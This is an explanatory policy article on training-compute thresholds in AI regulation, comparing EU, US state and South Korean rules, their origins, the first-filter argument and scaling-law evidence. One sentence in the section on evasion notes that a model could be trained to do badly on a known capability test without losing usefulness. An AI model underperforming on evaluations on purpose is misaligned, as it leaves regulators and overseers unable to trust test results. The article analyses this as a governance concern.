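# Limitations of compute thresholds as a basis for AI governance

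## What is a training-compute threshold, and which laws use one?

A training-compute threshold is a number in a law or regulation used to classify AI models by how much arithmetic it took to train them. When a model's training exceeds that number of operations, its developer takes on duties such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents to a regulator. Developers of models below the threshold have lighter duties or none. The European Union sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher.

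All of these rules target general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, and especially the most capable ones. The first such threshold appeared in a US presidential order in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three state laws use the same number. The approach has had critics from the start, and its supporters accept much of the criticism. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues defend thresholds as one of the best options available. But they warn that better algorithms could sharply reduce the compute an advanced model needs, and they would use a threshold only as a first filter that prompts closer scrutiny.

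### The arithmetic of training

An AI model of this kind consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the data. Each adjustment takes multiplications and additions, and computers do most of them in floating-point notation, which stores a number as a whole number and an exponent (12.345 is stored as 12345 × 10^-3). Each multiplication or addition done this way is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training in whole-number arithmetic.

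A FLOP is a unit of computational work, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The abbreviations are so similar that even specialists confuse them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, mistakenly spells out the "FLOPs" in the state bills as operations per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the FLOP count to the distance a car has travelled. A slow cluster of chips running for a year can perform as many operations as a fast one running for a month, and the thresholds treat the two training runs the same.

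Developers use these operations in stages. In pretraining, traditionally by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Each answer the finished model gives to users takes further operations, known as inference compute, which the thresholds don't count. California's law, and the New York and Illinois laws modelled on it, count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU's text refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, and the rules for what goes into that sum are complicated enough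 to need separate treatment.

For pretraining, a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the network multiplies an incoming value by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass then calculates how the prediction error depends on each parameter and on each intermediate value in the network. Each of those two calculations takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass takes four operations. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of compute, such as that used to relate tokens to one another across a long text. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters.

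Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, makes a convenient example because the company published both inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU threshold and well under half the American one. EU law therefore presumes that the model is risky, while California law does not count it as a "frontier model".

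The formula also partly explains why compute appeals to regulators. If they set separate limits on parameters and training data, they would have to decide how to treat a small model trained on a great deal of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that training compute is typically proportional to the product of the two quantities, so a single threshold can stand in for both, and that developers can estimate compute fairly easily.

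### What 10^26 operations take in chips and money

The scale of 10^26 operations is easier to grasp when converted into chip time. The H100, the Nvidia chip behind many of the large models of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed close to 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training. Chips in a big cluster run below that peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the peak, then 10^26 operations take roughly 69 million chip-hours. That is almost 8,000 years for one chip, or about 29 days for a cluster of 100,000.

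At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because prices vary with contract length and market conditions, newer chips do more work per dollar, and the figure excludes salaries, data and the failed experiments that precede a final run. On the same assumptions, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 costs about $14 million, and training Llama 3.1 405B costs about $53 million. A well-funded start-up can therefore raise enough to reach the European threshold, but few organisations would spend enough on a single training run to reach the American one.

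### The laws and their numbers

The table lists the US federal order first, then the rules of the EU, the three American states and South Korea. A companion test is a condition, usually financial, that applies in addition to the compute threshold.

| Rule | Compute line | Date | Companion test | Duty above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | October 2023 | None | Report to the federal government | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
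| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | June 2024 | None, but the provider can contest the classification | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10^23 | July 2025 | Model generates language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In use; guidance only |
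| California SB 1047 | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Bill of February 2024 | Compute cost over $100 million; over $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits, ban on release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | September 2025 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency reports, incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
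| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | As in California, with faster incident reports and a disclosure filing | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | July 2026 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
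| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 | In force January 2026 | Further criteria on technology and risk | Manage risk over the system's life cycle; monitor and respond to incidents | In force |

#### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, contained what Pistillo and colleagues call the first living example of a training-compute threshold. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the training run, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of safety tests. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order let companies that filed their reports train and release any model without a licence. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office, and no federal compute threshold has replaced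 it.

#### Two European lines

The EU's AI Act places two tiers of duties on the companies behind general-purpose AI models. Training compute helps determine which models fall into each tier, but its legal force differs greatly between the two.

The lower boundary separates general-purpose models from other models. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence across a wide range of tasks, which a company cannot easily measure. The European Commission therefore adopted an indicative criterion in its guidelines. It presumes a model to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission gives examples of how the criterion can fail in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion but is not general-purpose, because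 it performs one narrow task. A broadly competent model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose even though it does not meet the criterion. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A provider in this lower tier must write technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model is in the upper tier.

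The upper tier consists of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a risk that the Act ties to the most advanced models and their significant effects on the European market. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a model belongs to this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged with suitable tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can amend this figure as technology changes.

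Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run is over. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if its arguments fall short, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers. The provider of a model designated this way must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

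Providers of models in the upper tier must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Llama 3.1 405B is one of these older models.

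#### California's veto and its second attempt

California's first bill went much further than the order that inspired it. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with a threshold of 10^26 operations and no cost requirement. The version the legislature passed covered a model only if that compute also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also applied to companies that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

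The $100 million cost test for full training runs could have excluded models that met the compute threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s costs about $140 million, which meets the test. Below roughly $1.44 per chip-hour, the same run costs less than $100 million, and its developer would have had no obligations. As computing prices fell, the cost test would have become the stricter of the two, and the amount of compute needed to meet it would have risen each year. The cost test for fine-tuning would have mattered far less, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million on the same assumptions, four times the $10 million minimum.

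The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, would have required a developer to secure a model, adopt a written safety protocol and build the capacity for a full shutdown before training began. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

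Exactly a year later he signed a less strict bill, also by Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations but drops the test based on the cost of compute. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must have broad training data, general-purpose output and adaptability to many tasks, so a weather model would not be covered however much compute it used. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started to, so a developer qualifies as soon as it begins a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

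The law then splits frontier developers by revenue. All of them must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering, for example, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Further duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds,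 such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and report to the state on risks from models they use internally. A young company that spends $140 million of its investors' money on a training run but sells little therefore has only the lighter duties.

#### New York and Illinois follow California

New York adopted almost the same text, but only after amending an earlier version. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The version she signed resembled SB 1047 in scope. According to a client alert on JD Supra, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. Distilling means using a large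 model or its outputs to train a smaller one of similar ability.

The amendment of March 2026 removed the cost test and the distillation provision. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now defines a frontier model in the same words as California's law. It also uses California's revenue figure to identify large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's summary, notes that the earlier text had used compute for this too. The amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York is stricter than California in other respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and large developers must file an ownership statement and pay a share of the new oversight office's running costs.

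In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million revenue test, and it shares New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also adds an audit requirement. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to check whether it has complied with its own framework and with the law's transparency rules, and must publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. California's vetoed SB 1047 included a stricter version of it.

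It is unclear how long the state laws will last. The White House has urged Congress to override them, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to CSIS. No federal bill on frontier models has become law.

#### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP, the same number used in American rules. The decree also adds criteria on how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people, so compute alone does not determine whether a system qualifies. The duties on companies whose systems qualify look more European. These companies must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life cycle, and have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

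### What the line does in each law

The laws differ in the legal effect of crossing the threshold at least as much as in its size, though the two powers of ten attract most of the attention. In the three American states, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model. A foundation model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations meets it, and its developer has no procedure for arguing that the model is harmless. Officials cannot extend the definition to a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, however dangerous it proves. California's legislators acknowledge in their SB 53 findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and they leave that case to future legislation.

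The EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations creates a rebuttable presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A provider above the threshold can contest the presumption but bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is concerned about it. Errors in the number therefore do less harm than they would in a definition, provided that somebody notices and corrects them. The Commission needs staff, evidence and time to do so, and providers must be willing to contest the presumption. If neither acts, the presumption has the same effect as a definition.

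Executive Order 14110 also used its threshold to define which models the rule covered, but crossing it triggered only reporting requirements. A badly placed threshold does limited harm in such a rule. If it is too low, some companies file unnecessary reports, and if it is too high, the government misses information it might have wanted. The same error in SB 1047 would have subjected a harmless model to audits and shutdown requirements, or exempted a dangerous one from a ban on release. How much weight to give the objection that 10^26 is the wrong number therefore depends on what each rule uses the threshold for.

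### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The lowest of the three European and American figures, 10^23 FLOP, has a published derivation. The Commission began with a remark in the AI Act's preamble that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. It then looked at how much compute such models typically use. It first proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final text. The Commission raised this to 10^23 after deciding that several of the smaller models in its sample, built by academic groups and research non-profits, were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Under the 6ND rule, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B was trained on.

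Article 51 and the executive order do not connect the two larger numbers to a test result or a level of danger, but the numbers can be compared with the models of the time. OpenAI never disclosed the training compute of GPT-4, the most capable model on the market in 2023, but outside estimates put it at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. EU negotiators, who reached their political agreement that December, set their threshold just below that estimate, where it would cover GPT-4 and very little else. This fits the Act's concept of high-impact capabilities, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The American order set its threshold at about five times the GPT-4 estimate, beyond any model then publicly known, so that it would apply to the next generation and leave existing products alone. This threshold was also meant as a stopgap until the Commerce Department had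 worked out proper technical criteria.

Both figures were set relative to the leading models of a single year and rounded to a power of ten. This rounding is coarse, because each step up or down the scale changes the cost of a qualifying run by a factor of ten. The American figure is still in use, although the reasoning behind it no longer holds. CSIS traces the high thresholds in the state bills to the 2023 order, and New York and Illinois then matched California's wording for consistency. When Illinois adopted 10^26 in July 2026, the stopgap figure was almost three years old and the order that contained it had been void for eighteen months.

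## Why did regulators choose compute?

Lawmakers gave little reason for setting thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but the case for using compute at all is much better developed. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, list six properties that make compute useful to regulators. They argue that regulators need a test they can apply early and cheaply to every developer, and that compute is the best one now available, although they do not think it measures danger well.

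### What compute offers a regulator

Compute's most important and most disputed property is its link to risk, which runs through three steps. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, the error in its predictions, in regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability. More capable models tend to carry more risk, because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and will rely on them in more places where failure does serious harm. Each step is a correlation with exceptions, and the errors add up, so Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Compute still gives regulators a reason to look at some models before others.

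Compute is easy to calculate, so companies can tell whether a law covers them without arguing about what counts as dangerous. The European Commission wanted this certainty for the many companies that must check their status under the AI Act. In its guidelines, the Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" but adopts it as the most suitable approach for now.

Regulators can apply a compute threshold before a model exists, because developers budget their chips before a large run and know the approximate total in advance. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, which is why governments fall back on compute, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Some duties are useless if they apply too late. A thief can copy a model's weights on the day training ends, so security has to be in place before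 anyone tests the finished model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Newsom's request, adds that a developer can hardly follow rules about training data if it discovers only after deployment that the rules applied.

Developers can't easily evade a compute threshold by using less compute, because with a given architecture and training method, less compute produces a weaker model. By contrast, a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test without making it less useful. Better algorithms do let developers reach the same ability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler class this as natural progress, not evasion. That distinction helps in judging a developer's motives but is less useful to a regulator, since the threshold misses a dangerous model below it in either case.

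Outsiders can also check, at least in principle, how much compute a developer used. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and Pistillo and colleagues suggest using those records to calculate a customer's total operations. This need not reveal the model's architecture or data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, however, argues that outside testers can repeat an evaluation but can confirm training compute only if somebody can monitor the developer's machines. Citing an earlier New York AI law, it also warns that many companies may decide a law does not cover them if the decision is theirs alone.

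Finally, compute tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts start-ups and universities without a separate rule for small organisations. But as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold reaches smaller developers each year without anyone deciding to include them. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, half the estimate given earlier because they made more optimistic assumptions about chips. The number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $3.5 million in 2026 and $1.75 million in 2028.

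### Compute against the alternatives

Heim and Koessler graded eleven possible metrics on these properties. The table gives their grades for compute and four alternatives. The grades, which they describe as a first pass, reflect their judgement rather than measurements.

| Metric | Link to risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training | Outside verification | Link to cost |
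|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Capability test results | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |

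Compute has the best grade in every column except the link to risk, where test results beat it. Its advantages are mostly administrative.

Parameter count is almost as suitable a measure as compute, and anyone with the model can count parameters. But some designs use only part of the network for each token, so a developer can add parameters without a matching gain in ability. Developers can also prune parameters from a finished model with little loss of performance. For data, a regulator can count tokens but has no agreed unit for their quality, and a small amount of good data can be as useful as a larger amount of poorer data.

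The number of users is a good indicator of the risk of accidents and everyday misuse. The EU's Digital Services Act uses it to identify very large online platforms, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users, because lawmakers there worry about reach. But regulators can count an AI model's users only after release, and the count doesn't help them judge the danger of a model stolen before then. Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but developers can run them only once there is something to test, and a model may have abilities that the tests fail to find.

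The best metric depends on how much weight the first column gets. A regulator interested mainly in risk would choose tests over compute. Heim and Koessler instead use both, one after the other.

### The first-filter argument

Their central principle is that heavier duties should be triggered by better measures. A crude measure should trigger duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, and regulators should base costly or final decisions on better measures. Regulators would therefore use compute thresholds to identify models that may matter and to make their developers spend money on understanding the risks. Precautions such as tight security can also start at the threshold, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. The model's final safeguards should depend on evaluations and risk assessments.

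Other fields also use a simple threshold to decide what needs closer study. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a thorough study only if it does. Heim and Koessler would also not base most AI rules on compute. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a system, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

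*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) places the compute filter in a sequence with two other kinds of threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give working instructions for a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours.

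Koessler and colleagues propose that society, through its regulators, first decide how large an increase in the chance of, say, a mass-casualty attack it is willing to accept. Analysts would then map the steps from a model's help to an actual attack, and estimate how much biological skill in a model would raise the chance by more than that. That level of skill would become the capability threshold, and the compute threshold would determine which developers must test for it. Regulators would not use compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

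The later parts of this sequence are still unfinished. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues considered risk estimates too unreliable to determine decisions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tried to derive capability thresholds from expected harm. It proposed a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, though important numbers were still uncertain, and found that the key expert estimates for biological risks did not yet exist. Models selected by a compute filter therefore move to a stage with few settled standards, which makes it tempting for lawmakers to rely more on the compute figure than its defenders intended.

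### How many misses can a filter bear?

A false alarm leads to one unnecessary examination, which corrects the mistake. But a dangerous model below the threshold is never examined, so that mistake goes uncorrected. Suppose a compute threshold catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and tests recognise 95 per cent of those. Together they find 85.5 per cent of dangerous models (0.90 × 0.95). Perfect tests would raise the total only to 90 per cent.

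How many misses are acceptable depends on the stakes. Examining one more model is worth the money if

p × r × H > c

where p is the chance that the model will contribute to a disaster if nobody examines it, H the cost of the disaster, r the share of the expected harm that an examination would prevent, and c the cost of the examination. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion of damage. If an examination costs $1 million and prevents half of the expected harm, it pays for itself whenever p is above 1 in 500. The $1 million and the one-half are assumptions for the sake of the example, but quite different ones would still leave the acceptable chance small. The filter should pass over only models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

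The misses of a compute threshold are also unlikely to be independent. Once a developer finds a way to build a dangerous model below the threshold, others can copy the method, so a threshold that missed one model in a hundred may soon miss many more.

If the largest models gain a dangerous ability first, a compute threshold can be useful even if it misses many later models, as long as it catches the first. Regulators who monitor the largest models will learn of the ability early and be less surprised when smaller models acquire it. Pistillo and colleagues argue that careful work at the frontier can give society time to develop safety practices and defences before an ability spreads.

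The reply works for rules that collect information, but not for rules meant to prevent dangerous models from existing at all. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could restrain advanced AI, says training thresholds are effective only if models below them "remain non-dangerous". Under such rules, a single dangerous model missed by the threshold could defeat the purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that people will disagree about whether they would rather tolerate needless audits or dangerous systems that escape proper scrutiny, so technical analysis alone cannot settle the right miss rate.

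### When the duties attach to the number

The EU AI Act nearly fits the filter model. Heim and Koessler see its requirements for notification, evaluation and incident reporting as forms of scrutiny, which a compute threshold may properly trigger. The duties to mitigate risks and secure the model seem to go further than scrutiny, but they argue that the Act's codes of practice can vary the required safeguards based on evaluation results.

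A provider that thinks its model has been wrongly classified will find it hard to have the classification removed. The European Commission holds that the duties apply as soon as the model meets the legal condition, and that contesting the classification does not suspend them. They end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted its arguments. Showing that the model has good safeguards is not enough, because in the Commission's view the model still presents the risk that the safeguards address. When the Commission judges whether the model is among the most advanced, it also considers how far the training compute exceeds 10^25, the same threshold that led to the classification.

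These rules sensibly keep the duties in force during a challenge, since every provider would otherwise have a reason to file one. But they also make false alarms more expensive than assumed in the filter argument, because the provider pays for evaluations, continuous risk assessment and security while it waits for a decision.

The three American state laws have no second stage in which officials could exempt a harmless model above the compute threshold or add a dangerous one below it. A crude measure still suits these laws because the publishing and reporting duties they impose are fairly light. Covering a harmless model is therefore a smaller problem than missing a dangerous one.

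### The 2024 argument, two years on

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and quantity of computation or on a system's actual risks. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the following month by the AI policy outlet Transformer, argued that regulators could consider both by testing every model above a compute threshold and then basing restrictions on the results. Without a threshold, it said, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands of harmless ones, and only the biggest companies could afford to comply. It proposed a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and that expected for GPT-5, to be raised if the tests found nothing dangerous.

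Of the reasons for choosing compute, the need for a cheap way to decide which models to test has held up best. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that regulators should not use compute alone, but concludes that it may work best as a cheap initial screen. *Beyond Training* (2026) criticises current laws for ignoring what happens after training, but it also keeps thresholds as a useful first check.

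The promise that only a handful of large companies would face the rules has held up less well, because thresholds protect small developers only if regulators keep adjusting them. Transformer assumed a threshold that rose slowly over time, but Europe's has not changed. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported above 10^25 and thought there might be a handful more. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass that threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

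Later evidence has also weakened the premise that the models with the most training compute will be the first to become dangerous. Transformer cited OpenAI's o1, which uses extra inference compute to reason before it answers, as an example of the problem. It suggested counting compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference, or covering any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. California's law counts reinforcement learning compute. But *Beyond Training* finds that no existing regime imposes a duty based on inference compute, and none of the three state laws has a clause on similar abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* now calls pretraining compute "a good example of how a proxy can go wrong", because reinforcement learning and inference have grown in importance.

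Transformer's timetable also depended on existing models being safe. In 2024 it wrote that asking a model for help with a biological weapon or a devastating cyberattack yielded little more than a Google search. But between March and June 2025, the California working group added several paragraphs of new evidence on the risks of frontier models to its draft. Once models on the market have dangerous abilities, regulators also have to deal with those abilities spreading to smaller models. Transformer left open whether thresholds should then fall to cover the smaller models or keep rising with the frontier.

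## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Compute thresholds make sense only if models trained with more compute can generally do more. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) traces this assumption to scaling laws, the regular patterns that link compute to a model's loss, or average prediction error. These patterns are very reliable, but regulators care about particular abilities rather than average error. Compute predicts those abilities well among models of the same generation built in the same way, but poorly across models from different years and developers.

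### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the loss each model reached:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

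L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the parameter penalty by 21 per cent, and doubling the tokens cuts the data penalty by 18 per cent.

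The formula accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in loss on four collections of training runs in *Skaling* (2026). It is less accurate far outside the range of the fit, where its errors on two of the collections were three to six times as large as inside it. The constants are also less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula to 245 of the original data points and got 1.89 for E and 0.45 for β.

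With the original constants and the best mix of parameters and data, the formula gives a loss of about 1.85 at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 1.80 at the US threshold of 10^26. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the models DeepMind trained to fit the formula. The predicted loss falls smoothly as compute increases, so the formula provides no basis for setting a legal threshold at one figure rather than another.

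### The same compute can buy different models

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer can therefore use the same compute to train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot, and the resulting models differ in what they can do.

Before 2022, most developers favoured large models. An earlier scaling law had suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had about one. To test the finding, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data. The table compares the two with Megatron-Turing NLG, the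 largest model of this kind at the time. The compute figures come from the 6ND rule and the loss figures from the formula. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | WinoGrande | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.99 | 70.1% | 79.3% |
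| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 74.9% | 83.7% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 1.99 | 73.0% | 78.2% |

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0 per cent, while guessing would score 25 per cent. According to the formula, a model of Gopher's size would need about 745 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, which would take about twice Chinchilla's compute. Megatron-Turing NLG used nearly 50 per cent more compute than Chinchilla but did worse on almost every test given to both. A threshold of 7 × 10^23 FLOP would have exempted Chinchilla, the better model, and covered Megatron-Turing NLG.

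The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the way it split text into tokens and the mix of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at this scale. Still, much of the gain came from using a similar amount of compute differently, which a compute count can't show.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now train small models on far more data than the 20-to-1 ratio recommends. They do this because smaller models are cheaper to run, even though the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, had almost 1,900 training tokens per parameter. By the formula, a larger model could have reached the same loss with about half the compute. A compute count therefore makes models trained this way look more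 capable than they are.

### From loss to particular skills

Loss is a logarithmic measure of the probability a model assigns to the correct next token. Gopher's predicted loss corresponds to a typical probability of 13.6 per cent, and Chinchilla's to 14.4 per cent. This small improvement came with very different changes in individual subjects. Chinchilla scored almost 18 percentage points higher than Gopher in conceptual physics but 5 points lower in college mathematics.

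Loss is an imperfect guide to specific skills, partly because it averages over every token in a huge body of text. Most of those tokens have nothing to do with chemistry or computer security, so a model can improve on ordinary prose without improving at a rare skill. Tests also tend to mark whole answers, which can make steady progress on individual steps look like a sudden jump in ability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete about 12 per cent of such tasks. At 95 per cent per step it will complete about 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it will complete about 82 per cent.

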